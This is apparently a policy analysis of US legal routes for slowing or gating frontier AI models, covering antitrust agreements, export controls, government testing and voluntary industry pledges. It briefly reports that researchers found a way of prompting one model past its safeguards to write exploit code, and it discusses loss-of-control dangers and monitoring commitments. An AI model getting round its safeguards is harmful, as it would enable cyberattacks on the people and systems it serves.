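Only the government can start the process. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the president must first find that current conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. This is a low threshold, because the threat need only be possible. The president can then consult companies directly or delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, such as a cabinet secretary. When a department sponsors the agreement in this way, the procedure is as follows:

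1. At least ten days before approaching any company, the sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC. The Attorney General must approve the talks before they begin.
2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs and that representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Outsiders may attend and submit written comments, although the sponsor can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. The chair sends a verbatim transcript to both agencies.
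3. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress, which does not vote on it. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and must publish that finding.
4. Once the agreement is in force, a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out. The companies keep records that the sponsor and both antitrust agencies can inspect. The Attorney General or the sponsor can change or end the agreement at any time.
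5. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat their findings.

Companies can also write plans of action, which set out how they will carry out an agreement and need the same approvals. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* already set general rules for such agreements, so a new sponsor might not have to write its own. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to the consultations or to an approved agreement. A standing group of chief executives could therefore meet under section 708 without a charter or a balanced membership, though the section has its own rules on openness.

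### What the antitrust defence covers

A company can defend itself in civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws by showing that it followed an approved agreement. The defence is therefore available against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general as well as the Justice Department. It also covers what companies do while drafting an agreement that the government initiated.

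Plaintiffs can still sue, and the company must then prove that it complied with section 708 and kept to the terms of the agreement. Its conduct must fall within the agreement's scope, and the president or the sponsor must have "actively supervised" the arrangement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. This burden of proof is more favourable to companies than the one in the bill by Senators Schiff and Banks, which would make companies prove their own purpose.

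Section 708 also gives companies a defence to some breach-of-contract claims, if they broke the contract mainly because of something they did under an agreement during an emergency. That could matter to an AI company that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date.

### Permanent and temporary parts of the Act

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Section 708, which lets the government sponsor agreements, is one of four provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The definition of "national defense," the section's central term, does expire. If Congress let the Act lapse, the government could still sponsor agreements, but the Act would no longer define that term. A court would probably keep using the old definition, but company lawyers would notice that it had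 expired.

Congress has renewed the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The provisions still lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot award new contracts that take priority over a company's other work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains.

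The latest long extension of the Act's temporary provisions was due to end on 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill, H.R. 7688, that would renew them until 2031, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Congress appears to have passed a short extension instead. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that runs until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and an August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Defense Production Act. On 22 October, Trump invoked the Act's temporary funding powers for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Those powers were therefore probably still in force, but Congress does not appear to have passed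 a longer renewal by early December.

### Agreements on medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions

The FTC describes section 708 as a way to solve production and distribution problems that impair defence preparedness. It gives the example of an agreement by shipping companies to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a military emergency.

The government used the section more broadly during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 27 March 2020, Trump delegated his powers under it to the Secretaries of Health and Homeland Security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then sponsored an agreement on making and distributing critical medical supplies, which took effect on 17 August. The first plan of action, for protective equipment, followed in December. Companies could tell FEMA what supplies they had and where those supplies were going, information that rivals would normally keep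 from one another. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA later acknowledged it might not have had enough trained staff to manage its powers under the Act.

A more recent agreement covers nuclear fuel. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated agreement and plans of action for a consortium of nuclear companies that the Energy Department sponsors (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*). The companies can plan together for every stage of the supply chain, from uranium mining to reprocessing, to end US reliance on foreign enriched uranium. This is long-term industrial planning, so an administration evidently doesn't need a sudden emergency to use section 708.

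Trump made the finding for another agreement in a memorandum of 11 June 2026. He determined that bottlenecks and fragile supply chains could impair the country's ability to produce enough munitions, and he delegated his section 708 powers to the Defense Secretary, according to Edwards's *Michael Cadenazzi* (2026). Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, wanted companies to "communicate and work together, essentially collude". In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*, he gives the example of bringing every maker of solid rocket motors into one room to discuss how ten or twelve suppliers should approach the market. He had worked on the idea for nine months before Trump signed the memorandum, which only allowed the formal process to begin.

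All these agreements were meant to increase supply. They show that officials are willing to let competitors discuss capacity and customers under supervision, but none involved asking companies to withhold a product.

### The oil companies and the International Energy Agency

Section 708 has no procedure for coordinating with other governments. Congress wrote one for oil into a separate law. After Arab producers cut supplies in 1973, sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in November 1974. It created the framework for the International Energy Agency (IEA) and committed its members to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. The sharing system can start when the group or a single member loses supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. Governments then have to restrain demand, and the agency calculates which countries have more than their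 share of the remaining oil and which have less.

Governments could not move most of that oil themselves, so oil companies would have to reroute tankers and discuss with their rivals who would supply which country. Without legal protection, this could look like illegally dividing up markets. Section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 therefore gave the companies an antitrust defence for carrying out the IEA's emergency programme. Congress also specified that section 708 would not apply to these agreements.

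A full-time federal employee must normally call and chair meetings under section 252, and members of the public may attend. Congress relaxed both requirements for bodies that the IEA creates, since an American official would be unlikely to run an international agency's committees. But a full-time federal employee must still be present, and representatives of congressional committees must be allowed to attend. The oil companies' main forum is the IEA's Industry Advisory Board. Its meetings are open to the member companies and their lawyers, delegates from the member governments, and staff from the IEA and the European Commission. Officials from the US Energy, Justice and State Departments and the FTC may also attend.

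The Attorney General and the FTC take part in drafting the agreements and monitor the companies afterwards. Companies may exchange the information that an approved plan requires, mostly physical quantities such as production, imports, stocks and cargoes at sea. A conversation about next month's petrol prices would not be protected unless an approved plan required it. The government normally combines confidential company data before passing it to the IEA, so that other members cannot tell which company supplied it. In an emergency, the government can send more detail.

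The European Commission granted a separate exemption from its competition rules in 1983. From 1984 the IEA developed coordinated releases from emergency stocks as an alternative to sharing supplies, but the American defence in section 252 did not clearly cover work on those releases until Congress amended the section in 1998. By 2022 members had never fully activated the sharing system, though they had released stocks together several times, including in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022.

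The oil law is the best American precedent for protecting companies that help to carry out an international agreement. An equivalent for AI would let companies report their use of computing power to an international body, with antitrust officials present. But in the oil case, governments had agreed on a programme before Congress protected the companies, and no such programme exists for pacing AI development. The IEA's founders were also oil importers with a common interest in cushioning a shortage, and they did not need the consent of the producers that had caused it. An agreement to slow frontier AI would eventually need China's consent. It would also be harder to monitor if it covered AI capabilities, which are more difficult to measure than quantities of oil.

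### A delay agreement between four companies

Suppose four frontier companies want a six-month delay on any training run that exceeds a set amount of computing power and in which AI systems would do most of the research. They would first need a finding from the president. He could cite the July breach of Hugging Face as evidence that more capable models may threaten the computer systems that national defence depends on. If he doubted the danger or preferred faster development, the companies could not force him to make the finding.

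The Commerce Secretary would be a plausible sponsor because CAISI, the department's testing centre, already examines frontier models. The companies would have to wait for the Secretary's invitation. Section 708 would not protect earlier talks that they had organised themselves, such as those OpenAI's Chris Lehane described in September, even if those talks covered similar subjects.

An FTC representative would attend the drafting meetings with the companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already said he was alarmed by their request for an exemption. Smaller developers could attend the open sessions and object that the leading companies were protecting their position. The Commerce Department could close discussions of model weaknesses or trade secrets to the public, but it would still have to keep a transcript.

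The Attorney General's finding would probably be the hardest step. Officials would have to explain why the companies could not reduce the danger by sharing information, adopting a common test or slowing down individually. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model on its own would make this harder to explain, because it suggests that a company can act without its rivals. The companies could reply that they need an agreement because a six-month delay would hurt one company too much while the others continued. Their case would be stronger if they could show that one of them had shortened a safety test because of competition.

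The participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it. Four companies might qualify if officials defined the segment as frontier developers. However, Section 708 would not let the government force a fifth developer to join, and that developer could use the six months to catch up.

The text would need to define the delayed runs precisely, including the amount of computing power, the role of AI systems, the dates and any exceptions for safety research. The companies' defence would not cover anything outside those terms. For example, an agreement to keep subscription prices steady during the delay would be ordinary price fixing.

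CAISI staff would then have to supervise the delay. Attending meetings and taking notes might not be enough, because a plaintiff could argue that staff had not actively supervised the companies unless they had checked what the companies' computers were doing. Even with proper inspection, the agreement would remain voluntary. Section 708 has no penalty for leaving, so a company could withdraw in the third month and start its training run, and the others would probably follow.

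The statute's waiting periods add up to less than three weeks, but the pandemic agreement took nearly five months, even though officials were dealing with an emergency. Companies that wanted to delay a training run planned for the spring would need to ask the government well before then.

### Whether an Act about production can cover restraint

An opponent of the delay would argue that the Act exists to increase production. The heading of section 708 still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply". Mehra (2025) reads the whole Act this way in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She argues that presidents have traditionally used the Act to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and that it does not cover speculative dangers from future AI systems.

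The history of section 708 supports the companies' position. Until 2009, the purpose of an agreement had to include preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply" beyond essential civilian needs. Congress deleted those words and allowed agreements "to help provide for the national defense". Judges consult a heading mainly when the text beneath it is unclear, so the surviving heading is weak evidence that every agreement must increase supply. The section also plainly allows for some loss of competition, since it requires the Attorney General to look for a less anticompetitive alternative.

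The dispute would therefore depend on the definition of national defence. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and activities directly related to these. Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

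A delay fits that definition best if its purpose is to protect infrastructure from a particular danger. For example, the companies might agree not to train a model further until they had shown that it would not attack power grids or hospitals on its own. The government could reasonably call this infrastructure protection, even though the companies would be producing less. An agreement to slow automated research so that society had time to adapt would be much harder to defend on those grounds. Calling frontier models critical infrastructure wouldn't help much, since protecting a data centre from sabotage is different from using it less.

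Mehra's objection about future dangers is weaker for section 708 than for other parts of the Act. The president need only find that conditions "may pose" a threat, and Mehra accepts that manufacturers can use voluntary agreements to plan for future crises. The Supreme Court's demand for clear authorisation on questions of great economic importance would also be less of an obstacle to an agreement than to an order, because the companies would be free to refuse. But the agreement would deprive customers of antitrust claims they could otherwise bring, and courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

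A court could probably accept the narrow infrastructure agreement, but it might reject the broader slowdown. The companies would bear that risk, because a judge might decide years later that section 708 had never covered their agreement. Another permanent provision protects people from damages for complying with a government order that later proves invalid, but a voluntary agreement is not an order. Congress could remove the doubt by adding AI safety to the definition. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergencies to the definition, but not AI safety. It would also create a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI.

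### Compulsion under the same Act

Title I of the Act gives the president a very different power, to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use this power against Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass warrantless surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon gave it 72 hours to drop those limits, according to *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026).

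Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of carrying out its threat under the Act. The designation relied on a procurement law meant to keep foreign adversaries out of the defence industry. On the same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman said preserved the same two principles. Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming the government had retaliated against it for its speech and exceeded its legal powers.

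The Pentagon never carried out its threat to issue a Title I order, so it remains unsettled whether the government can make a company change how its model behaves. Lee and colleagues distinguish between requiring Anthropic to sell a product and requiring it to redesign one. They explain that developers build many safeguards into a model through training, so removing them produces a different system. If a court allowed such an order, the president could use Title I to demand a more permissive model, whereas the companies in the delay agreement would be asking for the government's help in being more cautious.

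A president might try to slow training indirectly through Title I's power to allocate materials and facilities, for example by reserving scarce AI chips for defence work. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president would have to find that the chips were scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without significant disruption. An order whose real purpose was to stop a training run would be vulnerable in court. H.R. 7688 would let the president require priority for government contracts only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

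The Act also lets the government demand information, and President Joe Biden used this power for AI in an executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report their large training runs, their protections for model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the results of safety tests. The interim reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ computing operations. Mehra argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Act, partly because the order also pursued aims such as reducing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content. The government's best reply was that the Act allows it to study the capabilities of industry, and a reporting duty is much closer to a study than an order to change a model would be.

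Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. A new reporting rule could help officials supervise a voluntary delay, because it could also cover developers that had refused to join. But the power to demand information is one of the Act's temporary provisions, and the maximum fine for withholding it is only $10,000. H.R. 7688 would raise that to $100,000, which is still trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power.

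## Pre-release testing and export controls in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to influence when frontier models reached the public, without using the Defense Production Act or any new statute. Officials tested unreleased models with the developers' consent. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, which the company then withdrew, and White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

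### Voluntary testing by CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its main work hardly changed, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI tests whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

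OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the institute in 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's AI policy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do. All five companies take part voluntarily, so CAISI cannot demand a model or block its release.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that officials can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and after release. NIST did not break the total down by company or report whether any test had delayed a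 release, so the figure does not show how much difference the evaluations made.

No statute makes CAISI permanent, which leaves it exposed to politics. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become its director. The administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

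### The executive order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked parts of the text. He signed it in private on 2 June (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The order included provisions on computer crime and gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary review framework.

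The benchmark measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. If a model scores above a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, can designate it a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been doing the government's testing until then. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would not meet the definition. In practice, models that are good at one are often good at the other, since both depend on programming.

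Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public release could come even later. According to the White House text, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

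A company that disagreed with a designation would have little on which to base a challenge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the record is classified, that the order sets no standard for designation, and that officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official announced that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish the text. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose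 weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering whether to include open models.

The secrecy weakens the scheme, which depends on companies volunteering. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a concern that companies officials had not invited might stay out because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order explicitly rejects licensing, but by August the government had barred foreigners from using one company's models and approved another company's customers one by one.

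### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

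Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon raised its concerns with the administration.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

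Anthropic did not know the nationality of its users. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but it can't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it therefore switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Guessing users' nationality would have been risky because violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

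Access returned in stages:

- **14 June:** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions.
- **15 June:** Anthropic's senior technical staff negotiated at the Commerce Department, where Cairncross joined them. The two sides had been in contact virtually every day since the order.
- **18 June:** Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal basis, his evidence and his conditions for lifting the order.
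- **26 June:** Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access to it. Fable 5 remained blocked.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again. It was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

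Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing and research.

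Whether the danger justified the order is disputed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit that Amazon had reported. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for outsiders to repeat. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

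The earlier government tests had not protected Anthropic, because a voluntary evaluation gives a company no right to keep its model on sale. By the end of June, Commerce had obtained promises of access and cooperation that the order of 2 June had left voluntary. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have made some of these promises anyway.

### The legal basis for the order

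The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software and technology leave the country. The regulations also cover technology shared with foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese engineer, for example, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not normally apply to permanent residents or refugees.

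Commerce usually publishes a list of the items that need a licence. It can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that particular transactions need one. The requirement binds the company immediately, without a hearing or a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment letters that name specific Chinese customers. Broader public restrictions have often followed.

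The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

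Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to fear military-intelligence use. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The firm found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person.

It is also doubtful whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The Act defines technology as information, such as an engine blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not specify which item people needed Fable 5 for.

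A more serious objection is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. A customer in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, but the model itself stays where it is. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The bill is not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers that officials already claim.

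The House members also asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Lutnick had completed the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. An evening letter to one company allows little opportunity for either step.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had gone beyond the statute. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order probably left the court with nothing to decide. If so, the department could issue a similar order without knowing whether it is legal.

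### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked the company to release the model in stages. Sam Altman discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. The next day, in a memo seen by The Information, he told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

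The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, and that OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House was making its choices. The public release was on 9 July, after OpenAI received what it called a green light. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

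OpenAI described all this as a request and cited no legal order, so it could presumably have refused. But the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, and a company that declined would have had to wonder whether the department would send it a letter. American developers were in something like the position of Chinese companies whose regulators summon them for a talk. OpenAI complied for 13 days, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

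None of this contradicted the executive order, because the order's disclaimer about licensing applies to only one section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control.

### What export controls can and cannot reach

Export law gives the government an effective way to control who may use an American model and where. Lutnick's letter required no vote, hearing or published evidence, and two leading models were unavailable within hours. The Commerce Department could also stop a company from sending a model's weights to a data centre abroad.

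It has much less power over how fast a company trains a model at home. Lutnick's letter covered exports, deemed exports and "in-country" transfers, but the regulations use that last term for transfers within a foreign country. An American in Texas who uses an American model is not exporting anything. A developer could therefore train a far more capable system in the United States and have its American researchers use it to build the next one. The rules on chip exports likewise affect training abroad.

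Commerce could slow training indirectly by imposing a licence requirement on an unfinished model, because a company's foreign researchers might have to stop working on it until their licences arrived. The delay would depend on how many foreigners the company employed rather than on how dangerous its model was, and some of those researchers might take their skills to another country. Blocking sales is an equally imprecise way to slow training. It costs a company revenue, but it also frees computing power that had been serving customers, which the company could use for more training.

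Export controls on closed models also don't restrict foreign alternatives. A bank in Seoul that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have downloaded a Chinese model the same evening. Officials designed the August framework for American developers who want to stay on good terms with the government. One consultant told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

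The suspension cut off companies and public bodies in allied countries along with everyone else, though those countries had done nothing to provoke it. The wording of the order covered even the British staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The first relaxation, on 26 June, favoured American institutions. Their new dependence on decisions in Washington frustrated European officials and other allies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). US officials had also worried that some Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

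Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that by August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. Under any agreement on pacing, an ally that limits its own AI development in return for access to American models needs to know that the access will last. But Lutnick had reserved the right to change his list of approved users "at any time".

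### What new legislation would add

Two days before the suspension, Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. It proposed protection against political favouritism and mandatory testing by a qualified outsider for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic repeated that it supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, but said that Lutnick's order had not been transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts.

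By early November Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft builds on Anthropic's earlier framework, which covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the framework, these developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review these developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

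The government could stop a model's release or use only if three conditions were met:

1. The danger is foreseeable and close at hand, and it could cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.
2. The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the halt. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

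Under these rules, Lutnick could not have acted by letter, and if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, he would have lost in court. A judge would give the company a hearing and the public a reasoned decision. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, so the procedure need not be slow. The high threshold is harder to defend. Officials would have to show that a disaster was near when their only evidence might be a few worrying test results. The legal standard would also come from one of the companies it was supposed to restrain.

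The dangers that would justify a halt do not include automated research, although Amodei had included it in June. The government therefore could not stop a model merely because it was making AI development too fast to control, the problem described in the employees' July statement. The limit on self-improvement Amodei proposed at the end of November would go further than his company's own draft.

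Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, testing before release, or ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none had become law by late November, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The administration had kept to voluntary measures such as the White House Accord of September. One of the strictest bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would prohibit developers from deploying a very large model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

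According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Legislators who like those state laws will want strong federal duties in return for giving them up.

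All these bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. With majorities in both houses, Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote, but they cannot pass one without Republican help. The June letter to Lutnick suggests that members of both parties would prefer fixed rules to private orders. Trump has less reason to want such rules, because a statute like Anthropic's would take away a power that his administration recently found it has. Even without a new law, Democratic committee chairs could summon Lutnick and demand the evidence behind the June order. They could also try to put a legal basis for CAISI into an annual spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto.

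## Two sets of company commitments: the White House Accord and the EU code of practice

The US government and the European Commission have also asked frontier AI companies to promise that they will control their models properly. President Trump convened the companies over lunch on 29 September 2026 without relying on any statute, and six of their leaders signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Commission convened developers, academics and campaigners in 2024 and 2025, as the EU's AI Act required. The resulting code of practice is much longer than the Accord and helps companies show that they are obeying the Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines.

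### The White House Accord

The companies themselves wrote the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about a pact. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped bring in other companies.

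The six signers were Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

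Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
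3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

None of this limits how fast a company develops AI. The outside audit resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed two weeks earlier, but the companies did not promise auditors the same access as employees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee for safety and security since 2024.

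The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They set no timetable and no procedure for adopting a standard, and no company has to follow one that the others favor. Each company polices itself under the Accord, which gives none of them the right to inspect a rival, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

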